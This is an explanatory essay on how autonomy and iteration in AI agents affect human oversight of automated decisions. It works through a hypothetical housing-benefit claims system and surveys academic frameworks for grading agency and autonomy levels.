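# Autonomy and iteration in AI agents, and what they mean for human control of automated decisions

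## What autonomy and iteration mean

An AI agent is a software system that selects and carries out actions towards a goal, whereas an ordinary chatbot or classifier only returns an answer. Many current agents run on a large language model, a program that generates text, including commands to other software. A system becomes more of an agent as it gains autonomy, meaning that it acts with less human involvement, or iteration, meaning that it acts repeatedly and the results of earlier rounds shape later ones. Both affect how much control people keep over the decisions that machines make about them.

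A city that pays housing benefit, which helps people on low incomes with their rent, might want software to review claims. One claimant has a part-time job, and the earnings she declared do not match her employer's records. The city could build four versions of the system, and she would fare quite differently under each.

In the advisory version, a model reads her claim once and scores how likely it is that the city is overpaying her. An officer looks at the score and the file, then decides.

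In the automatic version, the city has added autonomy but not iteration. The model and score are the same, but her payment now stops if the score is above a certain threshold, without an officer seeing the file first.

The step-by-step version involves a great deal of iteration but hardly any autonomy, because an officer decides on each proposal. An inquiry may run to forty exchanges. The system proposes asking for payslips, and the officer approves. The payslips arrive, the assessment changes, and the system proposes checking whether a second adult lives at the address, which the officer can also approve or refuse.

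In the unaided version, no person approves the system's actions. The system requests the documents, revises its assessment as replies come in, and cuts or stops the payment. If the tenant later wins an appeal, that result changes how the system handles the next claim.

### Working definitions

Autonomy is how far a system decides and acts without human involvement. The advisory and automatic versions could use identical scoring models, so inspecting the model would not show which version it belonged to. They differ in what the office does with the score. HIIG's *The age of machine autonomy?* (2023), an essay by Thomas Christian Bächle, argues more generally that autonomy is a relation between people and machines, not a property of the machine. The essay also distinguishes self-sufficiency (being able to take care of oneself) from self-directedness (being free from outside control). Only self-directedness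 is at issue in the benefit office, because the automatic version depends on city staff for every record it reads but still stops the payment without their involvement.

Annett and Giordano (2025), in *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence in Armed Conflict*, warn that a system may exercise autonomy in particular functions without being autonomous as a whole. A city could let its system request documents without approval but require an officer's signature before any payment stops. Asking how autonomous a system is therefore isn't very useful without specifying the function. Researchers also grade autonomy by levels, though *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) notes that the field has no standard way of doing so.

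A round is one cycle in which a system observes, acts and receives the result. Iteration is repeated rounds in which something left by earlier rounds, called carry-over, changes later ones. Repetition alone is not iteration. The automatic version could score every claim in the city each night for a year without iterating, because the tenant's score would be the same whichever claims the model had scored before hers. A rough test is whether the later rounds would have gone differently without the earlier ones.

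Agency is the capacity to act towards goals. It is a matter of degree, and calling software an agent does not imply that it is conscious. Philosophers often require more of an agent, above all that it have goals of its own, according to Facal's report from a symposium of philosophers and AI researchers, *Comparative Perspectives on Agency* (2026). Engineers do not agree on a definition either. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) surveys the field and finds no standard one. It compares OpenAI's definition, "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", with Anthropic's, which describes language models that direct their own processes and use of tools. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), which the Gradient Institute prepared for the Australian government, defines an agent as a system that runs in a loop of planning,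 acting and observing.

Under OpenAI's definition, the automatic version of the benefit office example is arguably an agent, since it completes a task independently, while the step-by-step version looks doubtful because it waits for an officer at every turn. Under the Australian definition, the step-by-step version is an agent and the automatic version is not. Each definition is based on only one of the two properties, which is a good reason to treat autonomy and iteration separately.

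*Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems* (2023) describes automated decision-making as the use of algorithms to decide or enact policies without human intervention. A slightly wider definition is more useful for questions of control: an automated decision is a decision about a person or an important matter that a machine makes or largely determines. By this definition, the advisory version can also produce automated decisions if its officers almost always follow the score.

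### How a language-model agent runs

Reid and colleagues describe a basic loop in which an agent plans how to make progress on the task, acts with the tools available, observes the outcome, and then starts again. The agent has three parts. The model does the planning. The harness, which is software around the model, turns the model's outputs into actions and the outcomes of those actions into inputs. The scaffold is further software that connects the model to particular tools and services, and sometimes to a memory.

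In the step-by-step version, the model first receives a text with its instructions and the tenant's file. It produces more text, including a request in a fixed format for the employer's records for March. The model has no access to those records itself. The harness recognises the request, runs the query and adds the answer to the end of the text. The model then reads the whole text again and produces its next request or a conclusion. The second round differs from the first because the model has more to read.

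The harness also determines how much autonomy the agent has. It can include approval checkpoints, where the loop pauses until a person agrees. A checkpoint before every action gives the city its step-by-step version. With no checkpoints, the same model with the same tools will investigate and stop payments on its own, though the city would still have to arrange for the results of one case to be passed to the next.

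Reid and colleagues use the word "plan" for output that people would associate with planning if a human had produced it, and do not claim that anything like human thought lies behind it. They point out that chess engines, self-driving cars and rule-based automation also have loops. Language-model agents differ in that one system can attempt a wider range of tasks.

### Where carry-over sits

One round can leave information for the next in four places. The places matter because people inspect and erase each one differently.

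The context is the text that the model reads in each round, including the record of the run so far. The basic loop needs nothing else. The context is easy to print out, and it disappears when the run ends unless the software saves it. Reid and colleagues list losing track of the task over longer contexts as a known failing of language models.

Stored memory is information that the software saves outside the model and returns to it in a later run. *Agency in Humans and AI* (Chai and Railton, 2026) gives the example of an agent that learns from past exchanges which films and showing times a person prefers, and later buys a cinema ticket without asking. But suppose the benefit office's system closes a case and saves a note that leases from a certain landlord are often false. Every later claim from that landlord's tenants would then start under suspicion, and the officer handling it might never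 see the note.

The trained weights are the numbers inside the model that determine how it responds to any given text. Training sets them, and they don't change in the basic loop. Chai and Railton contrast such static models with recent methods of test-time training, which let an agent adapt while it carries out a task. Weights can also change more slowly. The city could collect a year of decided claims and retrain its model on them, and a year's carry-over would then take effect all at once. Weights are by far the hardest of the four to read, because no line in them corresponds to a rule about landlords.

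The last place is outside the software, in the people and the world that the system acts on. The tenant's payment stops, she falls behind on the rent and loses the flat, and her next claim comes from a hostel. If the model scores hostel addresses as riskier, an earlier decision has helped to produce the evidence for a later one. An officer, too, may well read a proposal less carefully after approving a hundred sensible ones.

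This last location can turn repetition into iteration without anyone intending it. The automatic version does not iterate as long as its decisions don't affect its own later inputs. But suppose that each stopped payment is added to the claimant's record, and that the model treats past stoppages as a sign of risk. The system's outputs then affect what it later reads, which creates a feedback loop even though no engineer has changed the model. *Losing the Loop* (Annett and Giordano, 2026) describes a related military problem. Commanders see the effects of an operation through the same data systems that informed the decision to launch it, so they may infer the outcome when they should observe it.

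A theoretical model by van Lier and Muñoz-Gil (2024) is similar to this list of places. It defines agents as systems whose actions and goals always depend on three interacting factors: an accessible history, an adaptive repertoire and an external environment. Context and stored memory fall roughly under history, weights under repertoire, and people and the world under environment. Separating context from stored memory is useful in practice because only stored memory remains after the case ends.

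### What each property does to oversight

Human oversight means that people monitor a system and can correct, override or stop it. Autonomy and iteration make oversight harder at different points.

Autonomy removes occasions for a person to decide. An officer decides once per claim in the advisory version and perhaps forty times in the step-by-step version, but has no chance to decide before the money stops in the other two. Often this is why the system is built. Chai and Railton observe that a driverless taxi would be of little use if the passenger had to specify every action of the journey, and that a car about to crash has no time to consult anyone. They accept that this reduces human control. According to Reid and colleagues, the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific assessment backed by more than 30 countries, similarly states that agents in general give people fewer opportunities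 to intervene when things go wrong.

Counting the occasions on which a person can decide is a crude measure of human control, though. Annett and Giordano describe how operators can keep their formal authority but become supervisors rather than decision-makers, as the system ranks, filters and frames what they see and the pace of work leaves them less time to reflect. Their essay is a commentary that shows this shift is possible but doesn't measure how often it happens. In the advisory version, for example, an officer with a few minutes per file and a high score on the screen still has an occasion to decide, but may have little time to question the score.

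Iteration can change what the person approved. Suppose the officer in the step-by-step version approves a request for bank statements at the sixth exchange because the payslips look inconsistent. By the twenty-fifth exchange, the inquiry is about an undeclared partner, and the statements are being used for that instead. She approved every step, but nobody asked her to approve the new inquiry. The same can happen to a whole system. The city tests and approves the unaided version in January, and by June its stored memory holds notes from several hundred cases. Its name and weights are the same, but no one has tested how it behaves with those notes.

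Autonomy and iteration call for different solutions. An extra checkpoint gives a person another chance to decide, but she still wouldn't know whether the system behaves like the one the city tested. Wiping the memory and freezing the weights would keep the software as it was in January, but it wouldn't let anyone decide a particular tenant's rent.

Autonomy and iteration can also affect each other. *Stochastic, Dynamic, Fluid Autonomy in Agentic AI* (2025) describes a loop in which a system's autonomy in one interaction depends on its earlier autonomy and on how the user responded. The system may take less initiative after complaints that it took too much, and more after approval. This would not move an approval checkpoint in the harness, but if the model itself chooses when to consult an officer, months of easy approvals could make it consult less. Autonomy can in turn affect how a system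 learns from iteration. Chai and Railton argue that the more freedom to act AlphaZero had as it learned chess and Go by playing against itself, the more unfiltered feedback it received and the more deeply it could learn. Learning this way is acceptable in a board game, where a mistake can't leave someone without a home.

### The nearest established terms

The distinction between autonomy and iteration is a working one. No standard or textbook appears to define the two together as separate properties. The closest wording is Annett and Giordano's phrase "iteratively autonomous", which they apply to military systems that work through recursive learning and algorithmic feedback. They deserve credit for pairing the two ideas and for the point that autonomy attaches to functions. But their phrase combines the properties, so it can't describe the automatic version or the step-by-step version, each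 of which has one property without the other. They also call for a common lexicon across the US military and its allies.

Among official bodies, the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, comes closest to classifying systems by autonomy and iteration. Its *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is* suggests that future classifications could distinguish systems by level of autonomy, degree of adaptiveness, domain and scale of impact. Adaptiveness, in OECD and EU definitions, is a system's capacity to change after deployment. Iteration is broader. A system that handles benefit cases with fixed weights and memory that is cleared after each case does not adapt in any lasting way, but within a case, its fortieth exchange with an officer still depends on the previous thirty-nine.

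Academic lists tend to include autonomy and learning separately rather than as a pair. Lassiter and Bent use five dimensions of agency. Iteration would fall partly under learning and adaptation, and partly under temporal coherence, the ability to stay consistent across memory, context and intent. Chai and Railton list seven capacities. The sixth is learning from the gap between expected and actual results. The seventh is autonomy, which they define as exercising the other six without outside control. Under this definition, a system can learn a great deal while people still control it closely.

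*Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) offers a rival pair of terms. It contrasts autonomy, meaning the user's role in the loop, with "agency" in a narrower sense, meaning roughly the system's reach. A new tool or data source adds agency only if it expands what the system can accomplish in the task at hand. Giving the benefit system access to tax records could therefore raise its agency without changing its autonomy. This pair may well be more useful for someone deciding on permissions, since the law limits agency by restricting the data a system may reach, and autonomy by reserving certain decisions for people. But it leaves out iteration, so it doesn't distinguish a system on its first exchange with the tenant's file from one on its fortieth.

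## How theories of artificial agency treat the two properties

Nearly every theory of artificial agency includes autonomy, but theorists agree much less about iteration. Some include it under a name such as learning or adaptability, some treat it as part of autonomy, and some leave it out. The choice matters in practice because an auditor who works from a theory will tend to examine the properties it lists.

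### Three criteria and a choice of level

*On the Morality of Artificial Agents* (Floridi and Sanders, 2004), an influential early account, treats the two properties separately. It proposes three criteria for being an agent. A system is interactive if it responds to a stimulus by changing its state, autonomous if it can change its state without a stimulus, and adaptable if it can change the transition rules that determine how one state leads to the next.

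A system's next state can be written as *f*(*s*, *x*), where *s* is its present state, *x* is a stimulus, and *f* is the transition rule. Under these criteria, a system is interactive if *x* affects its next state, autonomous if it moves to a new state even when *x* is empty, and adaptable if it can replace *f*.

Floridi and Sanders wanted criteria they could apply to software without first deciding whether it has a mind. They argue that something can act for good or evil without free will, mental states or responsibility. In their account, an agent is morally good if all its actions respect a threshold set on what observers can measure, and evil if any action violates it. They accept that this greatly enlarges the class of moral agents, which they call the main drawback of their approach.

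The criteria apply only at a given level of abstraction, which is the set of features, or observables, that someone chooses when describing a system. Whether a thing counts as an agent therefore depends on the level. *Levellism and the Method of Abstraction* (2004), by the same authors, defends the method more generally and treats the levels as epistemological, meaning they belong to how people know and describe a thing.

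Whether the housing-benefit system counts as adaptable depends on this choice. An engineer who examines the step-by-step version can see the weights, the context and any stored memory. The context grows with every exchange, which changes the system's state, but the weights are fixed and the rule for turning a context into a proposal stays the same, so at his level the system isn't adaptable. The officer sees only documents going in and proposals coming out. A payslip that led to a routine query at the sixth exchange leads to a suspicion of fraud at the thirtieth. As far as she can tell, the rule has changed, which makes the system adaptable at her level.

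Autonomy also depends on the level of abstraction. If the automatic version rescores every claim at midnight and stops some payments, a description that includes the clock signal starting the run gives every change a stimulus, so the system is not autonomous. If the description leaves out the clock, payments stop without a prompt and the system is autonomous. Neither answer depends on whether an officer took part, because Floridi and Sanders define autonomy as freedom from prompting, not freedom from supervision. A system that stops a tenant's payment as soon as a new record arrives could be entirely unsupervised and still not be autonomous by their definition.

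The chapter *Levels of Abstraction and Morality* criticises both the use of levels to turn systems into moral agents and the three criteria themselves. It is fair to worry that people can choose a level to get the answer they want, but the purpose of a description limits which levels make sense. If the question is whether an officer can control the system, the relevant observables are the ones available to her. Telling her that the rule never changed doesn't help if she can't see the notes in memory that changed the outcome.

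Adaptability is still narrower than iteration. If a decision leads to the tenant losing her flat and she applies again from a hostel, that decision has changed a later input. Neither the engineer nor the officer would see the system's rule change, because the hostel address is just another stimulus. Her move would count as the system's own change only if someone defined the system to include her circumstances, which few people describing software would do.

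### Learning as a part of autonomy

The standard AI textbook, by Russell and Norvig, treats learning as part of autonomy. In a passage that Alan Chan and colleagues quote in *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems*, it defines an agent as lacking autonomy to the extent that it relies on its designer's prior knowledge rather than on its own perception and learning. On this view, a programmer who wrote every rule in a claims-handling system still controls it years later, even if no officer ever looks at its decisions.

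Dung (2025), in *Understanding Artificial Agency*, builds this idea into a wider theory. He gives each system a profile on five dimensions:

- goal-directedness, or seeking out certain states and keeping to them despite disturbance
- autonomy, or functioning without intentional intervention from outside
- efficacy, or affecting the world without someone else's mediation
- planning, especially over long periods
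- intentionality, or acting for reasons that the system can reflect on

Autonomy has two levels in this theory. A system is minimally autonomous if it can start behaving by itself. Animals and computer-controlled video game characters can, whereas ChatGPT acts only after someone prompts it. High autonomy also requires learning. A cat that gains new preferences over its lifetime is highly autonomous because nobody gave it those preferences. Dung argues that if a system's dispositions were all built in, its designer would still control much of its behaviour.

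Dung's scheme places human supervision mainly under efficacy, which he grades by whether a person must carry out the action on the machine's advice, only supervises and corrects the machine, or is absent. Similarly, Chan and colleagues say autonomy corresponds most closely to what they call directness of impact, the degree to which a system's actions affect the world without a human in the loop. Theorists can therefore disagree about how autonomous a system is even when they agree on the facts about it.

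The profile has an advantage over a single scale because it doesn't force every pair of systems into a ranking. In Dung's strict sense, one system has more agency than another only if it scores at least as high on every dimension and higher on some. The automatic version of the benefit system stops payments directly, so it seems to have more efficacy than the step-by-step version, but the step-by-step version may plan further ahead. If so, neither has more agency overall, and a city that asked which was "more agentic" would not get a useful answer.

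Treating learning as part of autonomy, though, can hide how much a system learns. High autonomy requires self-starting behaviour as well as learning, so a system that learns a great deal but always waits for a prompt doesn't reach even the minimal level. Suppose the step-by-step version keeps notes from each case and acts only when an officer opens a file. After a year it may treat tenants quite differently, but its autonomy score would still be as low as on its first day. Dung also makes learning part of planning, which requires a learned sensitivity to which steps are useful for later ones, but no dimension measures learning separately.

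Another problem with the argument about designers is that, although learning reduces a system's dependence on what its designer built in, it can increase its dependence on someone else. If the benefit system learns from which proposals officers approve, its proposals will probably come to reflect the officers' judgments. It would then depend less on its programmer and more on its supervisors, which does not seem to be a gain in autonomy if autonomy means independence from people in general.

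### Learning as a cause of autonomy, and the reverse

Iteration might instead be a cause of autonomy. *Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents* (2008), a response to Floridi and Sanders, asks whether an agent that changes its own programming could become so autonomous that its original designer is no longer responsible for its behaviour. The question only makes sense if self-modification and autonomy are distinct, since the first is supposed to cause the second.

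Chai and Railton describe an influence in the opposite direction, from autonomy to learning. They argue that every action is also an experiment, because an agent acts on an expectation and the outcome may differ from it. They apply this to AlphaZero, claiming that its freedom to act gave it more unfiltered feedback. AlphaZero's developers reported that its play improved as they removed human input. Human habits had presumably been keeping it from moves worth trying.

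The argument works well for games such as Go, which end with a clear result that the system always receives. In benefit decisions, the step-by-step version receives the officer's approval or refusal immediately after each proposal, perhaps forty times in a case. The unaided version, which acts without approval, learns that it was wrong if the tenant appeals and wins, but many people who lose money wrongly may never appeal. Greater autonomy could well mean less feedback here, and feedback from an unrepresentative group of claimants. Autonomy can therefore speed up learning or slow it down, depending on how errors are discovered.

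Chai and Railton's list gives the two properties separate entries, alongside representation, goal-directedness, expectation, decision-making, and planning and self-monitoring. Autonomy on this list applies to how a system exercises the other capacities, so a system can be autonomous in some of them and not in others. In a benefit office, for example, an officer might approve every request for documents while the software writes its memory notes with no one checking them. The system would have little autonomy in acting but a lot in learning, and the officer's approvals would not cover the notes.

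Their capacity of learning is again narrower than iteration, because it depends on a mismatch between expectation and outcome. A long context can change a model's next proposal without any such mismatch, and the tenant's move to the hostel changes her next claim even if the system revises nothing. Lassiter and Bent come somewhat closer to the full idea, because they list temporal coherence as well as learning and adaptation.

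The OECD's *The agentic AI landscape and its conceptual foundations* (2026) identifies the features that definitions of AI agents cite most often and maps them to the elements of the OECD's definition of an AI system. That definition includes both autonomy and adaptiveness, so a government using the comparison can consider the two separately, although adaptiveness doesn't cover changes that last for only one case.

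### Accounts that leave iteration out

Chan and colleagues name four characteristics that tend to increase agency, particularly in combination, but do not define agency itself. The four are underspecification (the degree to which a system can reach a goal without instructions on how to reach it), directness of impact, goal-directedness (acting as if designed to achieve a measurable objective) and long-term planning.

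Their example is a literature review. Someone using a search engine types the queries, opens the papers, follows the references and writes up the findings. A more agentic system does all of this when given only the topic. They use underspecification to distinguish their subject from earlier work on automated decisions. An ordinary scoring program has instructions for calculating a score, whereas an agent could receive the task "find out whether this tenant is being overpaid" and work out what to check.

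Long-term planning is distinct from iteration, although Chan and colleagues define it partly as making decisions that depend on one another over time. A system can plan without looking at results. It could decide on Monday to request payslips, then bank statements, then a visit, and carry out all three in that order whatever the payslips showed. A system can also iterate without long plans, for example by choosing only its next question, based on every earlier answer.

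Chan and colleagues discuss effects that depend on feedback. They note that some training procedures may lead even a simple predictive algorithm to shift users' interests instead of getting better at predicting them, and they count this as an increase in agency. But none of their four characteristics specifically covers the feedback that causes the shift, so someone checking a system against the list before launch could easily miss it.

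Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, describe AI agents along four dimensions. Autonomy is the capacity to act without external direction or control. Efficacy combines how much a system can change its environment with how consequential that environment is. Goal complexity is how far a system can break a goal into subgoals and balance them, and generality is the range of tasks it can handle. They grade each dimension from 0 to 5, combine the grades into an "agentic profile", and give four examples from 2025.

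| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo, which plays Go | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5, chat only | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Waymo driverless car | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

The profiles separate properties that people often confuse. A regulator who looked only at autonomy would treat AlphaGo and Claude 3.5 Sonnet alike because they have the same autonomy grade, even though AlphaGo can affect nothing outside a board game. The paper also suggests that one could approximate goal complexity by the length of the tasks a system completes reliably, measured by how long people take to do them. METR's time horizons are a measure of this sort.

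Kasirzadeh and Gabriel derived their dimensions from seven definitions of an agent, some of which already involved iteration. One refers to pursuing goals "over multiple iterations", a phrase they cite as evidence for efficacy, goal complexity and, as part of a longer quotation, generality. Another, by Franklin and Graesser, requires an agent to act so as to affect what it senses in the future, which is very nearly a definition of a feedback loop. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel place this definition under efficacy.

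They do mention empowerment, a measure that captures part of such a loop. It is an agent's capacity to influence its own future sensory inputs through its actions. On their suggested scale from 0 to 1, an agent that only observes scores close to zero, one with limited impact scores below 0.33, and one with comprehensive impact scores at least 0.67. A benefit system that can stop rent payments has some empowerment, because its decisions affect which claims arrive later. But empowerment doesn't measure whether an agent learns from its inputs, so two systems could score the same even if one learned from them and the other treated each input as new.

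The profile doesn't record whether or how a system learns. AlphaGo learned from professional games and then from playing against itself, but none of its four grades reflects this. A version that stopped learning before a match and one that kept learning between matches could receive the same profile, even though the difference would matter to an opponent.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel call agents' profiles dynamic. They observe that memory raises goal complexity by letting an agent carry out plans that need persistence, and they ask when one agent becomes a different agent. They recommend reassessing systems regularly in each deployment. This is sensible, but the changes they give as reasons are mostly made by developers or operators, such as new tools, a new architecture or a new setting. They do not list the notes that build up in the benefit system's memory. A reassessment triggered by a software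 update would miss the effect of those notes, though one held every six months might catch it.

Their framework is likely to be widely used. *Nature* published a version online in August 2026, *Agentic profiles for effective AI governance*, which keeps the four dimensions. The AI Agent Index (2025), a survey of thirty deployed agents, used almost the same list to select systems: autonomy, goal complexity, environmental interaction and generality. Its criteria for agency did not include whether a product retained anything from one task to the next.

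In *Agency from a causal perspective*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues give an even simpler account. They interpret agency as goal-directedness alone, meaning that a system acts as if it were trying to steer the world in some direction. This suits their question of what agency means in terms of cause and effect, but it doesn't by itself distinguish a system that pursues a goal under close supervision from one that pursues the same goal on its own.

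### One property without the other

Machines that are autonomous but do not iterate are common. Chan and colleagues use factory robots to illustrate autonomy without agency, because the robots run for long periods without an operator but affect only the product they are making. A robot that welds the ten-thousandth car door exactly as it welded the first is also autonomous without iterating. Chai and Railton's motion-sensitive light switch is an even simpler case, since it works without help and responds to each movement in the same way.

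Iteration without autonomy is less familiar. The step-by-step benefit system is one example, and an assistant that revises its proposals after each correction but never acts on them is another. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) lend some support to separating the two properties in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, where they argue that autonomy can be a deliberate design decision, separate from a system's capability and environment. If so, a developer can change when the system must consult a person without changing its model, tools or memory.

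Dung doubts that autonomy alone makes a system an agent. He imagines a robot that selects its movements entirely at random. It depends on nobody and affects the world directly, but it isn't an agent because its movements serve no purpose. He therefore requires a system to have some goal-directedness before it can score above zero on any other dimension of agency. In his minimal sense, a system has a goal if it seeks a state in many situations and maintains that state when something disturbs it. A pocket calculator has no goal in this sense because there is no state that it keeps seeking.

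By Dung's standard, the automatic version of the benefit system may not be an agent. It scores a file and stops a payment, but it doesn't check whether the overpayment ended or try another method if it didn't. Yet it can take away someone's rent money without a human decision. Because some of the most consequential automated decisions come from software that barely qualifies as an agent, a theory of agency alone is a poor guide to which systems need oversight.

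Dung's requirement also suggests that agency needs at least a simple feedback loop, since a system can't maintain a state against disturbance without registering the disturbance. But the system doesn't need to remember anything from one case to the next, and agents vary in how much they remember.

The evidence favours treating iteration as a separate dimension that can raise or lower autonomy. The cases above show that each can occur without the other, which would be impossible if learning were part of autonomy. Iteration is harder to control by design, however. A city can require an officer to approve every stopped payment. But even if it also clears the software's memory each night, it can't erase its officers' memories or undo an eviction, so a system that acts repeatedly on the same people will probably iterate to some extent whether or not anyone planned it.

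### The octopus's tentacle

Some philosophers reject the assumption all these theories start from, that AI systems can be agents. In *From AI to Octopi and Back*, Figà-Talamanca grants that current systems satisfy Floridi and Sanders's three criteria, but argues that an octopus's tentacle does too, and that a tentacle is not an agent.

About three-fifths of an octopus's nervous system is in its tentacles, and a severed tentacle keeps its reflexes for up to three hours. When the animal fetches food, the nerves in the tentacle determine where it bends, a difficult calculation for a limb without bones. The tentacle is interactive because it responds to its surroundings, and autonomous because it moves without waiting for the brain. It also appears to store patterns of movement learned from experience, which Figà-Talamanca counts as adaptivity.

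But observers call the movement "fetching" only because they see the food reach the octopus's mouth. If a severed tentacle made the same movement, with the same nerve activity, they couldn't tell whether it was fetching, inspecting or just twitching. In Figà-Talamanca's terms, the tentacle lacks functional unity, which requires a system to both generate and pursue its own goals. AI systems lack it too, because programmers and users supply their goals. The benefit system's change to an entry in a payment file counts as stopping an overpayment only because a city has rules about who should receive how much.

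Figà-Talamanca anticipates the reply that a sailor's work also makes full sense only as part of sailing a ship. He answers that an onlooker can recognise steering or giving orders as intentional without knowing about the voyage, but can't do the same for the movement of a compass needle. This answer is less convincing for language-model agents than for simpler software. If a log shows a system requesting payslips, finding that they conflict with declared earnings and asking the employer about the difference, the system's behaviour looks purposeful even to someone who doesn't know who set the task. Figà-Talamanca could still answer that the purpose came from the city, but many human employees also pursue purposes that someone else gave them. The disagreement is then about whether an agent must be able to set its own goals.

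The comparison is weakest on adaptability, the criterion closest to iteration. Floridi and Sanders require a system to be able to change its transition rules. Figà-Talamanca acknowledges that the octopus's central brain stores what the animal learns about objects, and he says only that the tentacle likely acquires movement patterns. His example of an adaptive AI system is a self-driving car that changes its route when it is told of an obstacle. If its route-planning program is fixed, the car is only changing state in response to a stimulus. It would be adaptable in the strict sense if meeting obstacles changed how it planned later journeys. A tentacle that only carried out stored patterns would also fail the adaptability criterion, so it would not work as a counterexample.

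Dung's reply is more general. He assumes that artificial agents are conceptually possible because a theory that rules them out in advance can't describe how AI systems differ from one another. He also uses a weaker notion of a goal, under which a system has a goal if attributing it to the system helps people predict, understand or control what the system does, wherever the goal came from. Figà-Talamanca thinks that such a broad use empties the word "agent" of its meaning. Dung's argument doesn't refute this, but it gives a reason to use the word anyway when comparing machines.

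Figà-Talamanca instead calls AI systems "responsive and contested scaffolds". A scaffold is a part of the environment that people use to help them think or act. It is responsive if it can change its behaviour somewhat independently of the user, and contested if it is hard to tell whose action the result is. An official who adopted this vocabulary would still need to know who can stop the system and whether its behaviour has changed.

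### Agency as a social status

In *Agents without Agency*, Timaite and Castelle (2025) draw on sociology and linguistic anthropology to argue that agency is a status that people give to one another, and sometimes to machines, in particular social settings, rather than a property of a single system. They cite a study in which some people who talked with chatbots regarded them as agents and others did not. On their view, whether something is an agent can vary with the observer and the legal context, so it makes no sense to say that a model's agency is increasing. They direct this criticism at Chan and colleagues by name.

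They also suspect a motive, since a company can more easily blame its model if the public believes that the model acts by itself. They want researchers to study how people come to treat a system as an agent, and regulators to decide when to allow this. In a related proposal in ethics, Brey (2014) describes artefacts as "moral factors" within networks of people and things, which lets him discuss their moral effects without calling them moral agents.

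Chan and colleagues had already answered the worry about blame by separating agency from responsibility. They note that the law can hold an employer liable for negligent hiring when an employee causes harm, so an agent's existence doesn't excuse whoever put it to work. They add that people who think AI agency is impossible will not notice when they are giving up their own agency to a machine. Dung sets aside research on how people attribute mental states to AI, because superficial features such as physical appearance influence those attributions. For example, a friendly voice might persuade a tenant that she is dealing with an agent, but it wouldn't change who can stop her payment.

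Neither reply shows that agency is a measurable quantity inside a model, and Timaite and Castelle are right that much of the literature is written as if it were. Autonomy and iteration depend less on whether agency is such a quantity. Autonomy, understood as the absence of human involvement, describes an arrangement between people and software. Timaite and Castelle accept that scales of autonomy are relational insofar as they measure how much control a person exercises, but they object when researchers then treat full autonomy as something a system could possess.

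Iteration also doesn't depend on whether the officer, the tenant or a court regards the software as an agent. The city could run the tenant's claim several times with the note about a landlord in the system's memory and several times without it. If the outcomes consistently differ, earlier cases have affected hers. The concern about blame applies more to how the city explains the result. A letter stating that "the system decided" to stop her payment would leave out the people who set the threshold, allowed the memory and chose not to have an officer check.

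## What makes a system more autonomous

People call software more autonomous when it can do more without help, when it has permission to do more, or when its user is less involved in the work. These changes may well happen together, but each can occur without the other two.

In the step-by-step version of the housing-benefit system, the software proposes each action in an inquiry and an officer approves or refuses it. Suppose the city replaces the language model with a better one, which detects that the tenant's payslips cover five weeks rather than four. This might explain why her declared earnings don't match her employer's records. The system can now do more without help, but it uses the same records as before and the officer still approves or refuses every step.

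The city could instead keep the old model and connect the system to tax records. This would extend the system's permissions without improving the model or changing the officer's role. Or the city could leave the software unchanged and require the officer's approval only for proposals to stop a payment. The system would then send requests for documents without her approval, which would reduce her role.

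Only the last change increases autonomy in the sense of how far a system decides and acts without human involvement. A supplier that tells the city its new model "can handle claims autonomously" is describing the model's ability, and the city could believe the supplier and still keep the officer.

### Ten levels, then four functions

Engineers graded the division of work between people and machines long before language models existed. In *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, Sheridan and Verplank (1978) studied how people operate underwater vehicles and robotic arms from a distance. Their work is the origin of a ten-level scale of automation. At level 1 a person does everything, and at level 10 the machine does the entire task without help or direction. Level 10 was out of reach for undersea work at the time. The practical interest was in the levels between, where an operator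 could hand a short task to a computer and take back control at any moment. One experimental arm could unscrew a nut this way, pulling on it after each turn to test whether it had come free.

*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) grades automation separately for four functions: gathering information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and acting. It does so because a single number doesn't show which part of a job the machine has taken over. The advisory benefit system, which only gives an officer a score, is highly automated in analysis and hardly at all in deciding or acting. The automatic version also decides and acts, since a high score stops the payment, but it gathers nothing beyond the file it receives. The step-by-step version gathers far more information than the automatic one but decides less. There is no single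 answer to which version is the most automated, but the four grades show a city where its officers still take part.

Parasuraman and colleagues also warn that automation changes people's work rather than merely replacing it. An officer who used to compare payslips with a claim form now judges whether to believe a score, which takes a different skill.

It is less certain that such grades predict what people will do. Jamieson and Skraaning, who study how operators work with automated systems, agree with another researcher, Kaber, that models based on human information processing may not describe behaviour in complex systems. They want research to move from constrained, artificial situations to the problems that designers of real systems face. The four grades still describe a benefit office's design well, but they are weak evidence of how carefully its officers will read the files.

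### Five roles for the user

Feng and colleagues define an agent's autonomy as the extent to which its developers design it to operate without its user's involvement. Their scale has five levels, based on the user's role.

| Level | User's role | Who does the work | How the user keeps control |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The user plans and leads; the agent helps on demand | Directs the whole workflow and approves anything the agent suggests |
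| 2 | Collaborator | Both plan and carry out tasks | Edits the shared plan and can take over the agent's work |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent leads and asks the user for advice | Pauses the agent and requests changes, but may have no way to take over |
| 4 | Approver | The agent works alone unless it is blocked or reaches a consequential action | Supplies missing items such as passwords, and approves or refuses |
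| 5 | Observer | The agent does everything | Reads the activity log and can switch the agent off |

An example meant to show that the level of autonomy is a design choice keeps the model, the tools and the request fixed and changes only the user's role. The user wants to know how generative AI has affected the American economy since ChatGPT's release in 2022. At level 1, the user searches for reports while the agent suggests search terms and summarises what the user finds. At level 2, when the agent finds a paywalled article, the user decides whether it is worth getting. A level 3 agent might ask what the user wants from the final report, whereas a level 4 agent chooses a format and asks only for confirmation. At level 5, the agent works around each obstacle and delivers a finished report.

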